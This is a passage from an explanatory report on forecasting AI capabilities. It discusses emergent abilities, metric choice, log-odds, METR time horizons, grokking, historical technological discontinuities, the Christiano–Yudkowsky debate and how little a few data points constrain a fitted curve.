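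Some sharp changes also remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pre-training loss, the average loss on the text they learn from, instead of by size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and repeatedly tested them on 12 datasets during training. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam and two sets of maths problems), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

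They wrote this pattern as a rule in which performance above chance is zero until the loss L falls below a threshold η. Since loss depends on model size, a threshold in loss implies a critical size. For a fixed amount of training data, with L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a, where L∞ is the lowest loss that more parameters can reach and N₀ and a are constants, it is:

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/a)

On the two exams, Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with the probability given to the correct option and with the Brier score, and the turning point remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as the mirage argument would predict, but it was no better than 0.75. A model gets that score by giving each of four options a probability of 25%, without knowing anything about the question. The early improvement is therefore no evidence that the models were learning to answer the questions, and a smooth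 curve like this can hide the point where an ability starts.

This is the best evidence against a purely metric-based explanation, but it shows a bend rather than a step. Scores climbed gradually as the loss kept falling past the threshold. The threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. The maths problems were scored only by exact match, so their turning points were not tested in the same way.

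Later work mostly supports the view that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a model cannot solve at all with fewer than a certain number of layers, so no metric could make the ability to solve it appear gradually. Within single training runs, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports sudden rises in the probability of the correct token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, also concludes that the metric explains only some cases, but leaves open which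 of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

These results come mainly from small models, artificial tasks or single training runs. They show that abrupt changes can happen, but not that a particular jump between two commercial models was an abrupt change.

### Smooth does not mean predictable

A smoother metric may remove a jump from a chart without making the next result easier to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied this problem with five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score followed its training compute.

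The first measure was the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, this had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. Counting only the probability given to the listed options, and rescaling it to add up to 100%, reduced the share of questions above that level to 40%. The share was no higher for the Brier score, and it was lower for accuracy.

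This is because these scores also depend on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% and there are three others. It answers correctly if each of the others gets 20%, but wrongly if one of them gets the remaining 60%. So predicting accuracy requires a forecast for each wrong option as well as for the right one. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because shifts between wrong options may not cancel out.

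A forecaster therefore needs to check both whether the finer measure follows a trend and whether it reliably predicts the result that matters. In the 32-step example, that prediction uses the formula p = q^32, which would no longer hold if the model learned to recover from errors.

### Capability has no unit of its own

We can't say which measure shows the true shape of AI progress, because no theory determines when two intervals of capability are equal, as the theory of heat does for temperature. Nobody knows whether moving from 20% to 30% on a benchmark is as large an improvement as moving from 80% to 90%. Scores are usually enough to judge which of two models is better, but comparing the sizes of two improvements requires equal intervals, and with any measure of capability we have to assume that the intervals are equal.

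A capability index uses the logistic function to set the distances between models. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, moving from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does moving from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped function could fit the scores about as well, and it would change the spacing between models but hardly change their order.

Time horizons can still have this problem, even though minutes are a real unit. The minutes measure how long a task takes a person, and a somewhat harder task often takes several times as long. That may be why steady gains on the index go with exponential growth in the horizon, as Ho and colleagues found.

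METR's revised estimates put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, the upgrade added 426, more than all previous progress combined. Measured in doublings, it added 1.3, compared with 6.3 between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The required success rate also matters. At 80%, the upgrade lengthened the horizon by only about 40%, or half a doubling.

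Any series in which each score is higher than the last can be rescaled, without changing the order of the scores, to make every gain equal or to make any chosen gain the largest. "Step" and "smooth" therefore describe a series on a particular scale, not capability itself.

A reported step can still be real. If ten models fall on a straight line on a scale that researchers chose in advance, and the eleventh lands far above it, the quantity being measured has departed from its earlier trend. Stretching the axis afterwards could bring the eleventh point back into line, but it might also put a kink in other series that had been straight. Many practical questions also don't need a unit of capability. For example, a company that wants to automate a task needs to know how often the model completes it.

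### One series on three scales

Log-odds are a common alternative to percentages. For a success rate p, they are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so moving from 98% to 99% is a larger change than moving from 50% to 60%.

This invented series shows how the choice of scale can change whether progress looks like a jump. Five models are released at equal intervals, and each model's log-odds of success on every task are one unit higher than the previous model's. The tasks take a person 40 seconds, 2 minutes, 30 minutes, 90 minutes and 4.5 hours, and each is one unit more difficult than the one before. The gap between 2 and 30 minutes is wide because Fithian found that difficulty hardly increases over that range.

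| Model | Success rate on a 30-minute task | Log-odds on that task | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | −2 | 40 seconds |
| B | 27% | −1 | 2 minutes |
| C | 50% | 0 | 30 minutes |
| D | 73% | 1 | 90 minutes |
| E | 88% | 2 | 4.5 hours |

In raw percentages, the gains are 15, 23, 23 and 15 points, so progress seems to be slowing by the end. In log-odds, every gain is the same and there is no step. The time horizon triples with three of the upgrades but grows 15-fold from B to C. On a logarithmic chart, that looks like a level shift at model C, about one and a half releases ahead of trend, although C improved on every task by exactly as much in log-odds as the others did.

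Real scores can also show different trends on different scales. On Anthropic's Firefox 147 test, the record for full exploits rose from 0.8% with Opus 4.6 to 72.4% with Mythos Preview, 88.4% with Mythos 5 and 98.0% with Mythos 5.1. The gains in percentage points are 71.6, 16.0 and 9.6, which suggests progress is slowing. In log-odds they are 5.8, 1.1 and 1.9, so the latest upgrade appears larger than the one before. It cut the failure rate by a factor of almost 6, from 11.6% to 2.0%, while the previous upgrade cut it by a factor of 2.4.

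The first gain is by far the largest on both scales, so that finding is more robust than the order of the other two. Log-odds are also imprecise near 0 and 100%. Mythos 5.1 failed only five times in 250 trials, and a few more failures would have reversed the order of the last two gains. At exactly 0 or 100%, log-odds are infinite, so they cannot measure the size of a gain from zero to a first success.

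### Choosing measures for a report

The right measure depends on the decision it has to inform.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often will the model finish this task? | Success rate on the whole task | Shows no progress while models score zero |
| How close are models that still fail? | Average steps completed, or another form of partial credit | The remaining steps may be the hardest |
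| Did a model improve more than usual? | Log-odds or a capability index | Depends on an assumed curve, and log-odds are imprecise near 0 and 100% |
| How long a task can the model handle? | Time horizon at the success rate the user needs | Depends on how human time relates to difficulty |
| When might models start to succeed? | Reliability per step, or probability of the correct answer | May not translate reliably into whole-task success |

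A report of a jump should include at least the success rate on the whole task and a finer measure that can change while the success rate is still zero. If only the success rate jumps, the model has probably improved steadily and passed a threshold, and the finer measure is the better basis for a forecast. If both rise well above their earlier trends, a real step is more likely, although a shared error, such as an unusually easy set of tasks, could have raised both. If the finer measure keeps rising while the success rate stays at zero, a first success may be close.

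Testers should choose both measures before they see the results. Someone who chooses afterwards, with enough metrics to pick from, can usually find one that shows the jump or smooth curve they want.

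## How real step changes arise, and how often

If a jump appears on every reasonable scale, something other than the metric must have caused it. The cause can be abrupt learning during training, chance differences between training runs, a new method, or a gap between the models that outsiders can see. The evidence on abrupt learning and chance differences comes mostly from small models, so it shows that such jumps are possible, but not how often they occur between commercial releases.

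### Abrupt learning within one training run

During training, language models suddenly learn to copy patterns from earlier in a text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this to components called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If "Anna Kowalska" has already appeared, an induction head makes "Kowalska" more likely after the next "Anna".

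"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, since a model that uses context should predict later tokens better. The gap widened abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as the model formed induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text. One-layer models did not show this change, because an induction head needs components in two successive layers to work together.

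Loss is a continuous measure, so pass-or-fail scoring cannot explain this jump. The heads' copying behaviour strengthened in the same short window, so it gave little warning. But commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so the jump is over long before release and never appears on a chart of released models.

Grokking is a case where a hidden measure did move before the visible jump. A network memorises its training examples, and much later, with no change in the data, it suddenly gets unseen examples right. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a small network that learned addition modulo 113 (the remainder when the sum is divided by 113). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and had memorised those after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it kept failing on the other pairs for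 thousands more passes.

The researchers then took the finished network apart. It had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to add the angles, using the identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w is one of a handful of frequencies the network had learned. Knowing this mechanism, the researchers could look for it in earlier checkpoints. When they deleted those frequencies from the network's output, the loss on the training pairs was steadily worse at each later checkpoint between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, so the network was relying more and more on the circle method. It succeeded on unseen pairs only afterwards, once weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had removed the memorised answers.

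So the mechanism grew gradually, even though the behaviour changed suddenly. This helps forecasters less than it seems to, because Nanda and colleagues worked out what to measure by studying a network that had already succeeded, and forecasters can't do that for a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Luck between training runs

Two training runs with the same design and data can produce different results if they use different random seeds. The seed is a number that determines a model's starting weights and usually the order in which it sees the data. For *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models on artificial tasks, changing only the seed. On some tasks the scores fell into two clusters, one for runs that had learned the skill and one for runs that had not. As the models got larger, the share of runs in each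 cluster changed gradually. Depending on the seeds, a plot of scores over the same range of sizes could show a nearly straight line or a sudden jump.

Suppose a run scores 90% if the model learns a skill and 10% if it doesn't, and the chance of learning it rises steadily over five model sizes.

| Model size | Chance of learning the skill | Average score over many runs | Most likely score of one run |
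|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 42% | 10% |
| 4 | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 74% | 90% |

The average has no threshold, but someone who trains one model of each size will most likely see a threshold between sizes 3 and 4. The average would have one too if the chance of learning the skill rose from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of sizes.

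This kind of luck differs from the sampling error in a test of ten attempts, because more attempts would only confirm that the lucky model really has the skill. The developer would have to repeat the training to find out how lucky the model was, and that is rarely affordable for the largest models. A commercial model therefore usually comes from a single training run, and part of its lead over its predecessor may be luck that the next run does not repeat.

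### New methods

A new method can move developers from one curve to another. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI compared GPT-4o with o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. The jump also appears in log-odds, where the gain is 3.0.

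Within the new method, however, the exam score rose smoothly as OpenAI gave o1 more training or more time to think. A curve fitted to older models could not have included this effect, because the amount of reasoning had barely varied among them. Methods like o1's can also change the slope of a trend, but showing that requires a statistical test on more than two models.

### Gaps between releases

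Steady progress can look like a step when outsiders see it only at intervals. Suppose a developer's best internal model gains one index point a month, and the developer releases models at intervals of three, three and nine months. Customers see gains of 3, 3 and 9 points. The last gain looks like a jump on a chart that lists the models in order, but plotting the models by release date puts them all on a straight line.

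An unusually large increase in training computation can put a model truly ahead of schedule. If developers usually increase computation fourfold each year, and one of them trains a model with 16 times the computation of the one it trained a year earlier, it has fitted two years of growth into one. The new model will be a year ahead of the trend even if ability rises smoothly with computation. This looks like a step only to someone who forecasts by date rather than by computation, so it makes sense to check how much computation a model used before looking for a breakthrough to explain its performance.

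### How small jumps add up to a smooth total

Overall measures such as loss can improve smoothly even if individual skills arrive abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assumed that knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they called quanta, that a network either has or lacks. They also assumed that networks learn the most useful pieces first, and that usefulness falls as a power law. If the k-th piece is needed for a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the error that remains after n pieces is roughly proportional to n^(−α), which is a smooth power law.

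The table works this out for an α of 1, assuming that each prediction needs exactly one piece and is wrong without it.

| Pieces learned | Predictions still wrong | Reduction in errors from the latest piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

With each piece, some predictions go from always wrong to always right, but by the hundredth piece this hardly changes the total. Real language models have a much smaller α, so their errors fall far more slowly. Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset of many separate subtasks. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, while the average loss followed a power law.

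In this model, a smooth overall trend is no evidence that any particular skill will arrive smoothly. Scores on a benchmark that depends on one skill will jump when models acquire it. Scores on a benchmark that draws on hundreds of skills will jump only if a new method delivers many of them at once, and a capability index could detect that kind of step.

### The historical record

Laboratory experiments cannot show how common large steps are, so AI Impacts looked at other technologies. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt change by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises (AI Impacts, 2019). They finished 21 case studies covering 38 trends, though *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also gives the number of trends as 37 in one place. They measured each change in years of progress at the earlier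 rate, minus the years that had actually passed, so a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of catching up did not count.

Ten events clearly produced more than a hundred years of progress at once, and five more clearly produced between ten and a hundred. Another 48 put a trend at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the earlier data behind that guess were noisy or sparse.

Nuclear weapons are the most familiar of the ten. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT per unit of weight to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts this step at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. That figure depends heavily on the curve assumed for the old trend, though the step is huge either way. On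 an exponential curve, these rounded numbers give about 5,600 years, because the old trend doubled twice in a thousand years and the new weapons added 11 more doublings. On a straight line, they give three million years.

The choice of curve does matter for the largest ships. The Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. It was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier warships better.

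The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how two gradual trends, in the speed and range of planes, can combine into a jump. The plane averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liners. This advanced the speed record for carrying a military payload across the ocean by the equivalent of 351 years of progress. Planes had been getting faster for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly the distance. Grace calculated that if the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had been able to cross the ocean at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Someone tracking the speed and range of planes could have seen the jump coming, but not someone tracking only Atlantic crossings. Gradual trends may combine into jumps in the same way on long AI tasks, such as AISI's 32-step network attack.

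### What the base rate can support

About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied (32%) had at least one clear step equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate. Such steps made up 14% of a trend's total progress on average, and 1.4% of new data points were steps of this size. AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound because its researchers looked for jumps, and a random sample of technologies would probably contain fewer.

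Whether a technology shows a step change also depends on which measure you use. Nuclear weapons were a leap in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. In aviation, the ability to fly at all came abruptly, but speed mostly increased without large jumps. A table in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, an online discussion, lists a big discontinuity with the Wright brothers. AI Impacts looked at airspeed records from 1903 onwards and found only one step of more than ten years' progress, a 19-year step in 1956.

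Across the whole study, features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, including the unclear ones, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Measures of a product's main purpose were also smoother than measures of incidental features. This suggests a narrow benchmark should jump more often than a broad measure of usefulness, though the categories are rough and the sample is small.

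For AI, the study's thresholds are a bigger problem than its selection. The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither had a step of ten years or more. But AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend based on only two years of earlier results. A language model that far ahead of trend would be major news. The study therefore gives no base rate for steps of six months or two years, the sizes that matter in current AI forecasts.

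Its most useful finding for a forecaster may be the link between discontinuities and changes in growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. In 1987, for example, a new material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress, and growth went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Growth can also stall after a discontinuity. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship than the Great Eastern for forty years. Grace calls the link with growth rates a quick observation that needs checking, but it is still a reason not to assume that a trend will return to its old slope after a jump.

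### Christiano's and Yudkowsky's readings

This record offers support to both sides of a long-running argument about whether the most powerful AI systems will arrive gradually. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021) debated this question.

Christiano expects gradual progress on whatever people are trying hard to improve. When many well-funded teams compete, they have already found the easy gains, and somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of any system first. Measures that nobody is optimising can change quickly. He thinks this explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans, because evolution was selecting for reproduction, not for the ability to do science. He attributes the jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, to investment. Individual programmers had written Go programs until a large laboratory took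 over, and he thought the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He also expected the usefulness of coding models to rise smoothly, with the size of each visible step depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release a model.

Yudkowsky accepts that some underlying quantity is nearly always continuous, but he denies that this limits what happens in the world. His clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction, where each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before. After 10,000 generations, a thousand neutrons dwindle to almost none if k is 0.999, but grow to about 22 million if k is 1.001. A reactor just below the threshold is technically a precursor, but it doesn't produce 99% of the effect. He argues that AI able to improve itself could cross a similar threshold, and that AlphaGo contained little new technology but broke the trend in Go.

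In AI Impacts' data, incidental features jumped more often than the features that technologies were mainly built to provide, which fits Christiano's view. Nuclear weapons fit his view less well, because armies had always wanted more powerful explosives, although spending also rose sharply with the Manhattan Project. Most of the measured progress did not come in large steps, even in trends chosen because they looked abrupt, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's view. His strongest cases involve feedback or a threshold, so the disagreement is largely about whether AI development has either, which past trends in other technologies can't settle.

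They also tried to say what would surprise them. Christiano would be surprised by a product worth far more than the research that went into it, or by an application that leapt from no value to massive value. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's coding model of 2021, would quickly reach annual revenue somewhere below $10 million and then double it every year. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. His view does rule out a long period of enormous economic impact before the decisive system. He did not expect the world economy to double over four years first, and his view also seemed to nearly rule out an AI industry with trillions of dollars in revenue and investment.

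Christiano fairly objected that a view which allows almost anything in the near term shouldn't get much credit when a jump occurs. If one forecaster gives a jump a 50% probability and another gives it 10%, the first should score better than the second if the jump happens and worse if it doesn't, but a forecaster who gives no probability can't be scored this way.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did put numbers on one event, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records Christiano's probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level, although the IMO certified only Google's result (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025). OpenAI's model scored 35 out of 42 points (*OpenAI claims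 IMO gold medal*, 2025). According to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed the outcome.

If the two forecasts are taken as 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability that Christiano did. By that arithmetic, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano had first suggested this update, then withdrew it as a rule for others because neither of them had thought about the question for long. He had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden AI takeoff from 30% to 50%, but that it would be little evidence about extrapolating trends. There was almost no trend in AI olympiad results to extrapolate, and investment in the field had been low.

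The gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) may not have been a step change. Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes the result as realising potential that was already visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the contest, solved one medium-difficulty problem from the 2025 paper when scored on the best of four tries, and it earned substantial partial credit on two others. However, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that the company's result did not come from a narrow method built for the task (quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). A general method could raise scores on many other tests at once, so those tests would be a better place to look for a step change than the medal.

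## Why a few points cannot pick out one curve

Before anyone can say that a new model is ahead of trend, they have to draw a curve through the earlier scores. With only three or four models, several kinds of curve fit about equally well but can give widely different predictions for the next score.

### Degrees of freedom

Two points determine a straight line, which passes through both exactly even if the scores are badly wrong. Similarly, a quadratic curve (y = a + bt + ct²) can pass through any three points with different dates. Such a perfect fit gives no information about how far the next point is likely to fall from the curve.

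The degrees of freedom are the number of points, n, minus the number of parameters, k. They appear in the usual estimate of the typical error:

s = √( Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (n − k) )

Here yᵢ is a model's actual score and ŷᵢ is the curve's value at that date. If n equals k, every difference yᵢ − ŷᵢ is zero and the denominator is also zero, so the error cannot be estimated.

For a straight line, the range that should contain a new observation with 95% probability is the prediction interval:

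ŷ₀ ± t* · s · √( 1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² )

The forecast for date x₀ is ŷ₀, and x̄ is the average date of the earlier models. Under the root, the 1 stands for the error in the new score, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The multiplier t* comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. It accounts for s being an estimate, which is imprecise when there are few points.

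| Points | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier t* | Half-width of interval, in units of s | Factor each way if s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 | 23 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The last two columns assume that the models are evenly spaced in time and that the forecast is for the next one. The last column also assumes that the line is fitted to the logarithms of the scores and that the scores typically miss it by about 20%. Under these assumptions, a fourth model narrows the forecast interval far more than the next six do together.

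The formula also assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that the true trend is a straight line. AI scores violate at least the independence assumption, because the models are tested on the same tasks and are often built from one another. The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that a straight line is the wrong kind of curve.

Extra parameters can make predictions worse even when there are enough points to estimate them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared the usual time-horizon fit, which gives each model its own slope, with about a dozen alternatives. It tested each fit by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A fit with one slope shared by all models made the best predictions.

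### Forecasting Claude Opus 4.6 from three earlier models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. A forecaster could have used these 50% time horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published a week earlier:

| Model | Release date | Day (x) | Horizon in minutes | Natural logarithm (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 0 | 60 | 4.094 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 164 | 214 | 5.366 |
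| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 273 | 320 | 5.768 |

An exponential trend is a straight line through the logarithms. The average day is 145.7 and the average logarithm is 5.076. Least squares gives the slope:

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = 236.5 / 37,769 = 0.00626 per day

The doubling time is ln 2 / 0.00626, or 111 days. Opus 4.6 came out on day 346, so the log of the forecast in minutes is 5.076 + 0.00626 · (346 − 145.7) = 6.330. The forecast is therefore e^6.330, or 561 minutes, which is 9.4 hours.

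The same three scores give different answers with other curves:

| Curve | Parameters | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 9.4 hours | 92 hours |
| Straight line in minutes | 2 | 6.5 hours | 12 hours |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | 3 | 5.7 hours | 46 minutes |

The quadratic passes through all three points exactly. It peaks in the first days of February 2026 and then falls, and a year later the best models would be worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fit has no visible flaw, so we need outside knowledge about AI to reject this forecast.

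METR later put Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. This figure includes a 3 March correction to a curve-fitting mistake that had raised the horizons of recent models by as much as a quarter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figure before the correction as about 14.5 hours. The three January scores are uncorrected, so comparing them with the corrected figure is approximate.

The exponential forecast came closest on either figure, but one result with this much uncertainty is weak evidence for it. Metavert gives METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 60.6 hours, which contains all three forecasts. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, closer to the straight-line forecast than to the exponential one. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can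 change a score.

The exponential's prediction interval extends from 8 minutes to 650 hours, or from a seventieth of the forecast to 70 times it. The curve's three misses, in logarithms, are −0.070, +0.175 and −0.105. Their squares add up to 0.0465, so with one degree of freedom s is √0.0465, or 0.216. The root in the formula is √(1 + 1/3 + 200.3²/37,769) = 1.548. Multiplying 12.7 by 0.216 and 1.548 gives 4.24, and e^4.24 is about 70.

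OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025 with a horizon of 121 minutes, could serve as a fourth point or replace the first one.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for Opus 4.6 | 95% interval | Factor each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5, Opus 4.5 | 111 days | 9.4 hours | 8 minutes to 650 hours | 70 |
| o3, GPT-5, Opus 4.5 | 158 days | 7.5 hours | 2.1 to 27 hours | 3.6 |
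| All four | 120 days | 9.0 hours | 1.9 to 42 hours | 4.7 |

Adding o3 cuts the factor from 70 to about 5, even though the typical error around the line rises slightly, from 0.216 to 0.233. The interval shrinks because the multiplier falls from 12.7 to 4.3.

In the second row, three points give a narrower interval than four because they happen to lie almost on a line. This effect is even clearer for the straight line in minutes, which misses each of its three scores by less than two minutes. The formula therefore gives an interval of only 5.9 to 7.1 hours, and the reported 12 hours is far outside it. METR's scores can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so a fit that close must be luck. If the assumptions hold, 95% of such intervals contain the new score in the long run, but with one degree of freedom any single interval may be far too wide or far too narrow.

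The choice of points is therefore a judgement that affects the answer. A frontier series includes only models that set a record, so it includes o3 but leaves out Claude Opus 4, which, a month after o3 appeared, METR gave a time horizon of 101 minutes. Going back to GPT-4 would add degrees of freedom but would require assuming that the rate of progress has been constant since 2023.

The scores themselves are also uncertain. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, but METR's fitted curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task of two to four hours. If we instead use 90 minutes, which is within METR's uncertainty interval, the three-model doubling time rises from 111 to 148 days and the forecast for Opus 4.6 falls to 7.8 hours.

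A longer range of dates makes it easier to tell curves apart. METR found that an exponential fits models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Over those six years, horizons grew from seconds to about an hour. In the nine months of the worked example, they grew only about fivefold, and an exponential and a straight line look much the same over so short a period.

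### Early data barely constrain a ceiling

A logistic curve needs a third parameter, the ceiling L, and this is the one that early data determine worst:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Long before the inflection point m, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is approximately:

y ≈ L · e^(−km) · e^(kt)

Well before its inflection point, a logistic curve with ceiling L and inflection point m is approximately an exponential with growth rate k. For a given k, the height of that exponential depends only on L · e^(−km), so a curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point can give almost exactly the same early scores. A ceiling ten times higher requires an inflection point only ln(10)/k later, which is about 13 months if the doubling time is four months.

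The table compares two such curves with an exponential. All three begin at about one hour and double every four months at first. The inflection points are at 27 months for the lower ceiling and 40 months for the higher one.

| Month | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 18 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
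| 24 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 36 | 84 | 339 | 512 |
| 48 | 98 | 804 | 4,096 |

After one year, the two logistic curves differ by 7%. After two years, when the lower curve is almost at its inflection point, they differ by a factor of 1.5, which is still within the usual error of one METR score. After four years, they differ by a factor of eight.

There is an exact rule for when the bend becomes visible. If E is the exponential that the logistic curve follows at first, then:

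y / E = 1 − y / L

A model at 10% of the ceiling is therefore 10% below the exponential, and one at half the ceiling is 50% below it. If each score can be wrong by a factor of two, a single model's score can't clearly show the ceiling until the trend is at least halfway to it. Scores from many models would show it sooner if their errors were independent.

For this reason, METR does not fit a logistic curve to time horizons. It warns on its tracker that, with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes". METR's other reason is that it had seen no sign of a slowdown, but by the rule above, we wouldn't expect to see one until the ceiling was fairly close.

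METR's actual data have the same weakness. The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* re-analyses the results for individual tasks with item response theory, the method behind capability indices. It tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time, where a straight line corresponds to an exponential time horizon, and all four fit about equally well.

| Growth of ability | Parameters | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
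|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

Using a quadratic instead of a straight line changes the first date by ten months and the second by two and a half years. Using the S-curve instead of either one changes whether the predicted event happens at all. The blogger also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date, but the data barely changed the range of dates the blogger had assumed at the start.

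A METR researcher objected in the comments that the main analysis used only recent models, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. When the blogger added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the data now had a kink that no single smooth curve matched well.

### A ceiling that later models passed

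Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 15 frontier models, which is a useful test because we can check the curve against later models. Its inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared in February 2026.

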